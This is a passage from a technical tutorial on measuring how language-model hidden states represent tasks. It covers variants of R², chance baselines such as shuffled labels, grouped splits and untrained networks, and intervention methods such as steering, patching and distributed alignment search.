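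An encoding R² of 0.18 sounds low, but 1 may not have been attainable. The fitted values Wz can vary in at most r independent directions, where r is the rank of the task variable: 1 for a single number and K − 1 for the labels of K tasks. No subspace with r dimensions holds more variance than the top r principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues use this to derive a ceiling:

encoding R² ≤ Cᵣ = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

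where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along all d principal components, from largest to smallest. On scenes in one of their two drawing styles, encoding R² was 0.212 and the ceiling for 12 coordinates was 0.609. The positions thus took up about 35% of the variance that any 12 factors could have explained linearly.

Dividing by the ceiling makes models with different spectra easier to compare, but a high ratio doesn't show that a variable is relevant to the task. In the 100-coordinate example, every principal component holds 1% of the variance, so the ceiling for a single number is 0.01. The task variable reaches 100% of that ceiling, but so would any of the 99 irrelevant coordinates.

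Encoding R² also depends on units, unlike decoding R² without a penalty. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, its variance becomes 100, and encoding R² rises from 0.01 to 100/199, or about 0.50, while decoding R² stays at 1. A few coordinates with very large variance could therefore dominate encoding R². Kutluozen and colleagues checked for this by rescaling every feature to the same variance, and their numbers hardly changed.

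### Reporting both directions of regression

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports both regressions because they support different claims. The study trained small transformers on the moves of a random walker that has to reach an endpoint on a grid after 20 steps. Only the walker's position and the number of steps so far, t, matter for predicting its future moves. The study therefore tested three features, the two position coordinates, each divided by t, and log t.

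A linear probe recovered these features well from the residual stream after the first attention block. It could have done so even if the features were a minor part of the hidden state, like z among its 99 neighbors. The opposite regression, from the features to the hidden state, ruled that out for the averaged hidden states that the study used. The three features explained 86–99% of the variance of these vectors, which have many times more entries.

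The study also trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a hidden state after each. These networks predicted the moves about as well as the transformers, and probes could recover the same features. But the features explained only 48–79% of the variance in the recurrent networks' hidden states. If the study had reported only decoding R², the two architectures would have looked much more alike.

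Many paths lead to the same cell at the same time, and the study averaged the hidden states over all of them before fitting the encoding regression. It sensibly did this because the three features are identical for all these paths and so can't explain differences among them. But the resulting R² is the share of the variance between averaged states, with each state given equal weight. The decoding regressions onto the next-step distribution, by contrast, used hidden states from individual paths.

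Averaging also hides information about the route. For example, the residual stream after attention still includes the vector for the latest move, and the average blends the vectors for all the moves that could have come last. Encoding R² on individual paths would probably be lower. The attention head gave nearly equal weight to every move so far, which is better evidence that the attention block discards the order of moves.

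### Projection R² and the effect of averaging

Projection R² starts from a subspace that the researcher has already estimated. Let Θ be a matrix with one task vector in each column. The projector onto the task subspace is

P = Θ(ΘᵀΘ)⁺Θᵀ

and P times a vector is the closest point to that vector in the subspace. The ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The formula needs it because task vectors sum to zero, which leaves ΘᵀΘ without an ordinary inverse. With c for the center that the researcher subtracts,

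projection R² = Σ‖P(h − c)‖² / Σ‖h − c‖²

In the earlier two-dimensional picture, the new antonym prompt was 3.3 units from the mean along the task direction and 0.6 units away from the line. Its projection R² is 3.3² / (3.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.97.

In the 100-coordinate example, the task subspace is the first axis, and projection R² for single hidden states is 1/100. This equals encoding R² only because nothing except the task moves the hidden state along that axis. Projection R² counts all the variance inside the subspace, whatever causes it, so it is at least as large as encoding R² for the task labels when both use the same hidden states and the task vectors are computed from those states. Projection R² also cannot exceed the ceiling Cᵣ, because the task subspace has at most r dimensions.

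Projection R² can be computed even for a prompt whose task has no vector of its own. Yan and colleagues use it to measure how much of the hidden state for an unfamiliar task lies in the subspace of the familiar ones. In their small transformers, they average the hidden states of 64 sequences from the same task at the same position, subtract the grand mean of the familiar tasks, and project the result onto that subspace.

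The averaging step can change the answer completely. Suppose that we average m sequences per task in the 100-coordinate example. The first coordinate stays at 1 or −1, because it is the same in every sequence for a task. Each of the other coordinates now has variance 1/m, so

projection R² = 1 / (1 + 99/m)

| Sequences averaged per task (m) | Projection R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 | 0.91 |

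The model and its hidden states are the same in every row. With one sequence, R² describes a typical hidden state, while with 1,024 it describes a mean in which most of the other content has averaged out. An R² of 0.91 would be weak evidence that the task makes up 91% of what the model represents at that position.

Yan and colleagues average to reduce the variation that comes from the particular tokens in each sequence. This is a good choice for interpreting low values, which is their purpose, because without averaging, even a task that lies wholly inside the subspace could score low if other content varied a lot. High values need more caution because averaging can raise R² considerably. In the middle layer they used to compare estimators, for example, token and task contribute about equal variance. If these were the only two sources and averaging removed the token's share at the usual rate,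 projection R² would be about 0.5 for single hidden states and 0.98 for means of 64.

For pretrained language models, the same paper uses single prompts and a different formula:

R² = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the closest point to h among all weighted combinations of the tasks' mean hidden states whose weights add up to one, and h̄ is the mean over all prompts. If h̄ is such a combination, this R² equals projection R² for one hidden state centered at h̄, by Pythagoras' theorem. Otherwise, h̄ can be closer to h than ĥ is, which makes R² negative. The average for ordinary prose in Qwen2.5-0.5B was −0.12, but a share of squared length cannot be negative. The values for small transformers and for language models are therefore not on the same scale, even though both appear as R² for a task subspace.

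The choice of center can also fix an R² in advance. Yan and colleagues gave a language model between 0 and 128 statements that one of three personas might make. At each number of statements, they subtracted the mean activation across the personas, which removes the effect of prompt length. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the subtraction leaves nothing and R² is 0 by construction, regardless of the model.

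Projection R² also depends only on the subspace. Swapping the labels of the two tasks in the 100-coordinate example gives each task the other's vector but leaves the line through them unchanged, so P and every projection R² stay the same. With three tasks, permuting the vectors or rotating them all within their plane also leaves P unchanged. A value near 1 shows that a hidden state lies close to the plane of the three tasks, but not which task it represents or which vector belongs to which task. Determining that requires the hidden state's coordinates within the plane or an intervention. Yan and colleagues found that steering worked much less well when vectors from the right plane were assigned to the wrong tasks.

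### Partial R²

The task is rarely the only thing that differs between prompts, and the other differences may be related to it. Partial R² measures what a variable adds to a regression that already includes the others:

partial R² = (R² with all variables − R² without this variable) / (1 − R² without this variable)

The shares of variance that Yan and colleagues reported for the task label at each layer are partial R² values, which control for the current token and the model's output scores. The task label and the current token hardly overlapped in their data (R² = 0.028), but the output scores overlapped much more with both the task (R² = 0.36) and the token (R² = 0.35). This overlap is unavoidable because a model has to use both to predict well. Separate regressions on each variable would count the shared variance more than once.

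Two additions to the 100-coordinate example show how partial R² can mislead. First, suppose the regression also includes an exact copy of z. Each variable has an encoding R² of 0.01 alone, and the two together also have an R² of 0.01, so each has a partial R² of 0, even though the hidden state contains the task exactly as before. A partial R² near 0 can therefore mean that the task is absent or that another variable in the regression carries the same information.

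If we replace the copy with variables that explain 98 of the 99 irrelevant coordinates, the regression has an R² of 0.98 without z and 0.99 with it. The partial R² of z is then 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The task still accounts for only 1% of the variance of the hidden state, but that is half of the variance that the other variables leave unexplained.

The same arithmetic applies to the task label's partial R² of about 0.70 in the middle layers of the Markov-chain model. All three groups of variables together explained 92–97% of the variance. For a partial R² of 0.70, the regression without the task label must have explained roughly 73–90%. The label therefore added roughly 7 to 19 percentage points of the total variance, which is substantial but far less than 70%. The current token had a partial R² of about 0.9 in the same layers. The two partial R² values add up to more than 1 because their denominators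 differ.

### Negative R² with a positive correlation

A probe whose R² is below 0 on new data may still track the task closely. Suppose that the task variable has variance 1 and that every prediction is exactly 3 too high. The average squared error is 9, so

R² = 1 − 9/1 = −8

The correlation between predictions and true values is 1, because correlation is unaffected by a constant shift. It is also unaffected by a positive change of scale. If each prediction is four times as far from the mean as the true value, in the same direction, each error is three times the true value's distance from the mean. The average squared error is again 9, so R² is again −8.

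Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to scenes in one drawing style and tested it on scenes in another. The predicted positions had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true ones, but R² fell as low as −58.8. A simple shift between the styles could not explain the low R², because they had subtracted the mean of each style's features. They attribute it to the different scales of the features in the two styles. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the scenes in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

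A very negative R² is therefore weak evidence that a direction has stopped carrying information about the task. Correlation is more relevant for checking whether the same direction still orders prompts correctly. R² is the right metric if the probe's output will be used as a measurement, because the shift and scale then matter as well.

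## How much R² would appear by chance?

If we give 8,000 prompts random numbers as labels and fit a least-squares probe to their 4,096-entry hidden states, the probe's R² on those prompts will average about 0.51, even though the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. Zero is therefore often the wrong baseline for a probe's R². It is also slightly too low for projection R², because even a random subspace captures a small part of any hidden state.

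### Random labels

The 0.51 follows from geometry. The labels of n prompts form a vector with n entries, and subtracting their mean leaves n − 1 dimensions. A probe with p weights can produce any set of predictions in a p-dimensional subspace of these, and least squares picks the point closest to the labels. Random labels have no preferred direction, so on average the subspace contains this share of their squared length:

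expected R² = p / (n − 1)

With 4,096 weights and 8,000 prompts, the expected R² for random labels is 4,096/7,999, or about 0.51. The standard deviation is only about 0.008, so nearly every set of random labels gives an R² close to 0.51. With 4,097 prompts or fewer, the probe normally fits any labels perfectly.

Adjusted R² corrects for the number of weights:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

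Its average for random labels is 0. The birth-year probe had the same dimensions as this example, and its R² of 0.93 becomes an adjusted R² of 0.86. This estimates how well the best linear probe would do if we had unlimited data to find it. The probe we actually have will do worse on new prompts, because it has also fitted noise. Held-out R² measures that probe directly. For random labels and normally distributed hidden states with 4,096 entries, the expected values are:

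| Prompts used for the fit | R² on the same prompts | R² on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | −4.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | −1.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 400,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Under the same assumption, a probe with an adjusted R² of 0.86 and 8,000 training prompts would have a held-out R² of about 0.71.

A ridge penalty pulls both columns toward 0, by an amount that depends on the penalty and on how the variance of the hidden states is distributed. Instead of working out a formula for each case, researchers can shuffle the labels, run the whole analysis again and repeat this many times. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which looks for directions that separate true from false statements, turns the results into a p-value:

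p-value = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real run) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

None of the 200 runs with shuffled labels matched the real run's R², so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Running more shuffles can take little compute. A ridge probe's predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so *Excess Separability* (2026) computes the matrix once for each layer and data split and reuses it for every shuffle. The paper estimates that a thousand shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

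Textbook formulas for the spread of chance scores are less reliable under cross-validation. Each part of the data takes a turn as the test set while the rest trains the probe, so the scores depend on one another. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that this dependence widens the distribution of chance scores, so the standard formula produces too many false positives. Instead of using this formula, the study ran its entire procedure on pure-noise features.

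### Keeping related prompts together

Held-out data is a fair test only if it is independent of the training data. Suppose we have 80 texts of 100 tokens each, and we train a probe to predict a random number assigned to each text rather than to each token. Hidden states from the same text usually have something in common, such as the topic or a character's name. If we split the tokens 80/20 at random, the probe trains on about 80 tokens from every text. It can learn to identify each text and output its number, so its held-out R² may be close to 1. If we instead put all the tokens of a text in the same set, the probe has no way to predict the test texts' numbers.

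Prompts made from one template raise the same problem. Ten prompts with identical examples and different query words are nearly copies, so they belong on the same side of the split. Shuffling also has to keep each group together. In the 80-text example, shuffling token by token would destroy the structure that inflates R² under a leaky split, so the baseline would be far too low.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports such a leak in its own first version. The probe was trained to predict which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies produced two rows of data, one the negative of the other and with the opposite label, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that fitted the first row automatically got the second right, and accuracy reached 84.5%. Accuracy was 61.5% with pairs kept together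 and a separate error in shortening the texts fixed.

A leak can also lower the score. A second probe in the same study used single replies, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training data. The partner contained the same conversation but had the opposite label, so the probe tended to predict the wrong label, and its accuracy was 21.75%, below the 50% expected from guessing. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found the same effect at layer 8 of its model, where accuracy was 24.4% with a leaky split and 56% with a clean one, so the leaky scores would have misled anyone using them to choose a layer.

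Not every dataset has this issue. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors inserted into a model's reasoning and compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept all variants of a problem together. The results for five models differed by at most 0.003 in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it is hard to know whether a dataset has the issue without running the comparison, and keeping groups together takes little extra work.

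### Choosing the best layer

Trying every layer and reporting the best one also raises the scores that appear by chance. Suppose none of 32 layers contains the property and the test set has 100 prompts. The correlation between predictions and labels then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the layers were independent, the largest of the 32 correlations would average about 0.2. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real effect is smaller. The effect also shrinks as the test set grows, and with 10,000 prompts the largest correlation would be around 0.02.

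The baseline includes this effect only if the researcher searches for the best layer again in every shuffled run. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) did this with 1,000 shuffles for probes that test whether a model is familiar with a name. Across the four models, the 95th percentile of the best shuffled AUROC ranged from 0.721 to 0.742. A score of 0.72 would look impressive against a chance level of 0.5. Part of the increase arises because the study flips any AUROC below 0.5 to the same distance above it, so 0.4 counts as 0.6. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also repeats its search over 29 layers in every shuffled run.

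*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) uses a similar comparison for R². It predicts the vector of an answer token from those of the query and separator tokens, and averages the three best R² values across all layers and 30 components. This average was close to 1 with the correct answers and close to 0 with shuffled answers. Both averages used the three best values, so selection cannot explain the high R² with the correct answers.

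The alternative is to choose the layer on separate data. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each of 50 data splits sets aside a fifth of the examples, chooses the layer and the penalty using only the rest, and then scores the probe once on the part set aside. Two recent comparisons show how much this can matter:

- *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model. Choosing the layer on the test data raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.
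- *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks trained on brain recordings. Choosing on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final one only because of this choice.

The second kind of error is more serious for a claim that the task appears in the middle layers, because it changes which layer looks best.

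### Control tasks

Shuffled labels show how well a probe can fit noise, but not whether it could memorize a meaningless rule that also works on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random tag, such as "verb" for "table", that stays the same in every sentence. The model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Memorizing works on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

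A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The hidden-layer probe's 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar, since the probe could have scored almost as high by memorizing a tag for each word.

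ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer. Simpler probes were more selective. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 cut its accuracy on random tags to 64.0%, while its accuracy on real tags fell by 0.2 points.

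*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural because its tags are random. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal probe would only have to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control task measures only the probe. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

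The second objection also applies to the ELMo results, since a layer that identifies words clearly will raise the control score for any probe. A control task is still a useful baseline because it shows how well this probe could score on these hidden states by memorizing. But we can't use it to determine how much of that score is due to the probe.

For task directions, the equivalent would be giving each template or query word a random task label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the idea to its "recovering" and "failed" hidden states. Hidden states from early in the written reasoning recover more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control gives all hidden states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps the higher recovery rate of early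 positions but removes any other link between hidden states and labels. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

### What the prompt gives away

Even a probe that passes these tests may be detecting an obvious feature of the text. Prompts for English-to-French translation contain French words, so word counts are enough to distinguish them from antonym prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) checked its test prompts for this problem. A classifier given only the counts of 725 words recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. A high probe score on those prompts would therefore be little evidence of what the model had computed.

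*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable* uses probes to predict whether a program will pass its tests before the model writes it. The probes had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After the study removed everything in the hidden states that a linear function of prompt length could predict, the probes still had an AUROC of 0.842.

Untrained networks offer a more general baseline. A network with the same architecture but random weights still passes on information about the words, but it has learned nothing about the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on many such networks and using their scores instead of those from shuffled runs in the p-value formula above. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found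 "active" brain regions because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

The paper applies the test to three probing problems, with 100 randomized networks each:

| Property | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beats guessing; no layer differs significantly from the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
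| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | The last layers clearly beat the random networks |

In the third problem, the baseline R² comes from the word vectors. A ridge probe on Pythia's word vectors, before the first layer, already had a held-out R² of about 0.45 for the coordinates of places. When the word vectors were kept and all layers were randomized, R² at the last layer was still about 0.38. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones, so the difference is real, but the paper calls the improvement slight. The standard deviation measures how much the randomized networks differ from one another, so a gap of 25 standard deviations can still be a small gain in R². Reporting the trained and randomized R² values side by side makes the size of the gain clear.

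*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar baseline for detecting features from raw coordinates in three recent language models. The scores were 0.60–0.68 with random weights and 0.76–0.84 with trained ones. The paper attributes the random-weight scores' excess over 0.5 to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, the largest advantage of an intermediate layer that remained after proper layer selection was 0.202, but the untrained copy of that network had a similar curve, so training could not have caused the advantage.

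Untrained networks may give a lower baseline R² on tasks such as antonyms, where the probe needs the relation between words rather than the words themselves. A high R² from a trained network would then be harder to dismiss. Word counts are still worth checking, because they can identify a task without that relation.

### Why random networks can score so well

Kutluozen and colleagues give a mathematical reason, based on earlier research on random features. Suppose that one can write the property z as an average over infinitely many random features of the input x:

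z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ_ω(x)

Here ω stands for the random settings of a feature, ψ_ω(x) is the feature's value and β(ω) is its weight. An untrained network with d such features is a random sample from this infinite collection. A probe can multiply each sampled feature by β(ω) and average the results to estimate the weighted average over the whole collection. The estimate's expected squared error is at most a constant divided by d, so adding features can make it as small as we like. The constant is larger for properties that depend on the input more intricately. Suitable weights therefore exist, but finding them still takes enough training examples.

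Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation. Each input started as a pair of numbers, z, each between −1 and 1. A fixed random formula turned z into 256 cosines of the form cos(w · z + b). A small network with one hidden layer received only these cosines and turned them into a feature vector with between 4 and 1,024 entries. The researchers left some networks with their random weights and trained others for 2,000 steps to produce features from which a linear readout could recover z. They trained some of these with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and some without it. They used 8,000 training points and 2,000 test points.

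The decoding R² of the random networks rose with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. From there on, decoding R² could not distinguish a trained network from a random one. Encoding R², the share of the features' variance that z explains, was very different at a width of 1,024:

| Network | Decoding R² | Encoding R² | Variance in the top two principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |
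| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

With weight decay, the features are almost a flat, two-dimensional copy of z. In the random networks, they form a curved surface that extends through many more dimensions, and the probe doesn't use most of it. Kutluozen and colleagues think weight decay matters because reading z from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves z into the directions with the most variance.

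They expected the random networks' encoding R² to approach 0 as width increased, and they attribute the plateau at 0.2 to the limits of finite networks. The input data may explain the plateau more simply. A linear function of z already explains about 25% of the variance of the 256 cosines that enter the network. Making the network wider adds more random features of the same kind, so there is no obvious reason for the linear share to fall. If so, the chance level of encoding R² depends on the input data, and 0.2 has no special meaning outside this simulation.

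Their tests on real models used image networks, nearly all of them vision transformers. With 768 features, the untrained DINOv3 was well short of the random-feature limit, even with a cross-validated penalty. Its encoding R² was 0.02, roughly a tenth of the trained network's. But on two standard sets of artificial images, dSprites and MPI3D, the untrained networks had the higher encoding R². Most of their variance lay in a few directions, so a high encoding R² is possible without any learning. Encoding R² therefore needs an untrained baseline too, and the values from vision may not carry over to language models.

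### Chance values for projection R²

To find the chance value of projection R², take a centered hidden state of length 1 and a k-dimensional subspace that points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. Choose perpendicular axes so that the first k span the subspace. The squared coordinates of the hidden state add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The first k therefore add up to

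expected projection R² = k/d

This holds for each hidden state separately, so it also holds for any collection of them. With three tasks, the task subspace is a plane, so in a model with 128-dimensional hidden states the R² expected by chance is 2/128, or about 0.016. With forty tasks in Llama-2-7B, it would be 39/4,096, or about 0.01.

A uniformly random subspace is often an unrealistic comparison, however. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and anything computed from them tends to favor the directions with high variance. A second baseline draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ as the hidden states. For a random direction v, the share of the total variance along it is

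vᵀΣv / (‖v‖² tr Σ)

Let λ₁ to λ_d be the variances along the principal components. The average of vᵀΣv is the sum of their squares, and both ‖v‖² and tr Σ average to their plain sum. The expected share is therefore about

(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² = 1 / PR

where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of the effective number of dimensions. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is exactly m. For k random directions the share is about k/PR, provided k is much smaller than PR.

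For example, let 8 of 128 directions have variance 15 and the other 120 have variance 1. The variances add up to 240 and their squares to 1,920, so the participation ratio (PR) is 240²/1,920 = 30. Two random directions drawn to match the data's covariance capture about 6% of the variance, compared with 1.6% for a uniformly random plane. A measured projection R² of 0.03 would be about twice the chance value for the uniformly random plane but only half the value for the matched directions.

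The gap can be much larger in practice. For two trained vision transformers on standard image sets, Kutluozen and colleagues report participation ratios between 8.7 and 16.6. By the formula, one matched direction would capture roughly 6–11% of the variance, while a uniformly random direction in 768 dimensions would capture 0.13%.

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, used the matched baseline on recordings from two monkeys, with 127 and 98 neurons. They computed the top ten principal components of neural activity while a monkey prepared to reach for a target, and the top ten during the movement. Each set captured very little of the variance in the other period. To check whether chance could explain this, they drew 10,000 random pairs of subspaces that matched the covariance of all the recordings. The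 real subspaces overlapped less than the random ones, which is good evidence that the brain keeps preparatory and movement activity separate.

The matched baseline can make unusually high overlap hard to detect. Its covariance matrix includes the variance that the tasks themselves produce, so random draws point partly into the task subspace. The uniform baseline is the less useful of the two for showing unusually low overlap, because the overlap it predicts is already close to zero. In 128 dimensions, a uniformly random plane captures less than 0.1% of a given hidden state's squared length about 6% of the time.

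A projection R² near 0 is weak evidence that a model has arranged two kinds of information at right angles, because two unrelated subspaces are usually almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Yan and colleagues say this about their own low values and compare them with random planes. A special arrangement becomes more plausible if the overlap is below the matched baseline, or if it was high early in training and then fell.

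## How can an intervention test whether a direction is used?

Whether a model uses a direction depends on what happens to its output when a hidden state changes along that direction, so the direct test is to change the hidden state and observe the output. The R² values so far can't replace this test, because they describe how hidden states and tasks vary together in a set of prompts and don't depend on the layers that come after the hidden state. Suppose we keep a model's first 12 layers and replace the rest with layers that ignore the task direction. The hidden states at layer 12 stay the same, and so does every R² computed from them, although the model no longer uses the direction.

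### Four ways to change a hidden state

The simplest intervention adds a vector, which researchers call steering:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If the model produces more antonyms as α rises, v gives some control over the behavior. But if the tasks naturally lie 3 units apart along v, α = 30 moves the hidden state far outside the range seen on real prompts. Emneby and colleagues derive the size of one of their edits from the probe. For a single property, the smallest change that moves the probe's prediction by δ is δw/‖w‖². This change shrinks as the weights grow, so if the weights are very large, the prediction can shift by the full δ after an edit that hardly affects the model.

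Removal uses the projector P from the formula for projection R²:

new h = h − γPh

The edit multiplies the part of the hidden state inside the subspace by 1 − γ. With γ = 1, that part becomes zero. With γ above 1, the edit over-subtracts and reverses the sign, so γ = 2.5 turns a component of 4 into −6. Yan and colleagues used values from 1.5 to 2.5 in their small transformers, and they describe the edit as amplified suppression rather than pure removal. Because the over-subtracted component is a fixed multiple of its old value, a new probe could read the task as well as before. A drop in performance then shows that later layers respond to the subspace, but not that the model fails when the information is missing.

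Plain removal can also unintentionally shift one task's prompts toward another's. In the earlier two-dimensional picture, the antonym prompts are centered at 5 along the task direction and the translation prompts at 0, so setting the component to zero moves the antonym prompts to the translation prompts' center along that direction. Subtracting P(h − h̄) instead, where h̄ is the mean over all prompts, puts both groups at 2.5.

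An interchange copies one component from a source prompt into a base prompt and leaves the rest of the base's hidden state alone:

new h = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Here v has length one. The new component is one the model produced for another prompt. Emneby and colleagues used this swap on the birth-year directions. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and averaged the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the swap should move this average from about 2 toward 8. They measure the size of the change, which they call causal operativity, separately from how well the new output matches the source, which they call intervention faithfulness. A direction that moved every prediction to 5 would have some operativity but little faithfulness.

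Patching replaces the whole hidden state:

new h = h_source

Hendel and colleagues did this with the final arrow. A successful patch shows that the hidden state contains enough information to specify the task, but not which direction in it matters. Researchers can narrow this down by patching smaller parts of the hidden state. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state influences each symbol. Patching the whole hidden state steered the output, and so did patching only its leading principal components or only the part picked out by a probe. The paper concludes that the probed subspace is causally sufficient.

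### Learning the direction from intervention outcomes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that chooses a direction by how well interchanges along it work. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher first writes a small program that might describe how the model solves the task. For each pair of prompts, the program gives the answer that should result if one of its variables took its value from the source. The search then repeats four steps:

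1. Rotate the hidden states of the base and the source with a matrix R.
2. Copy a chosen number of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust R so that the output comes closer to the program's answer.

The model's own weights stay fixed. The share of interchanges that produce the program's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

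Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and a positive output means "true":

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The base has p = 0 and q = 1, with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94) and output −1.2, which means "false". The source has p = q = 1 and hidden state (0.60, 1.28). If we give the base the source's value of p, the answer should become "true". Copying only h₁ from the source gives an output of −0.26, which is still "false". An interchange along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is "true". The network stores p separately from q, along a direction that combines both hidden units.

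On a harder problem, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were the same type, either both matched or both mismatched. DAS found subspaces for whether each pair matched with 100% interchange accuracy, while the best alternative tied to individual units reached 73%. Both accuracies were measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word's meaning implied the other's, again with 100% accuracy. A second search inside that subspace showed that it actually stored the identities of the two words, with about 97% accuracy. The same check on the equality network achieved only chance accuracy, which supports the claim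 that this network represents the comparison itself.

DAS can also exploit structure that training did not create. On untrained networks, its accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. DAS therefore needs an untrained baseline and held-out prompts for the same reasons a probe does. The researcher must also choose the size of the subspace, although a later variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size along with the rotation.

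### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A direction is sufficient for a task if setting it to the task's value makes the model perform the task. It is necessary if the model fails without it, and specific if changing it affects that task and little else. Each property needs its own test and control:

| Property | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the subspace and measure the drop on the task | Remove random subspaces of the same rank, with changes of the same size |
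| Sufficiency | Add the vector, or interchange it, and measure how often the model performs the task | Add random vectors of the same length, and check that the output stays coherent |
| Specificity | Make the same edit and measure what else changes | Test an unrelated task |

Removing a random direction can change a hidden state much less than removing a task direction with the same γ. In a model with 4,096-entry hidden states, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, while a task direction may contain several percent. The random controls of Yan and colleagues match the rank and γ, but not necessarily the size of the change. A stricter control would scale up the random change to the same length as the task change.

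Changing only one feature is difficult because feature directions overlap. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first also moves the projection onto the second by 3. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a bound on the resulting error in the output, assuming that hidden states are sums of feature vectors. The part of the bound due to the edit grows with the square of the edit's size and with the squared cosines between features.

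To reduce the overlap, Miller and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and penalized dictionary vectors that were not perpendicular to each other. They then fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B with the autoencoder in place. In one example, a math problem asks how many pages Mike writes in a year, and they swapped the feature for "Mike" for one associated with the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624. On 3,960 problems, they scored both whether the new name appeared and whether the reasoning remained intact. Both scores are necessary because an edit that did nothing would leave the reasoning intact, and an edit that made the new name appear could still break the reasoning.

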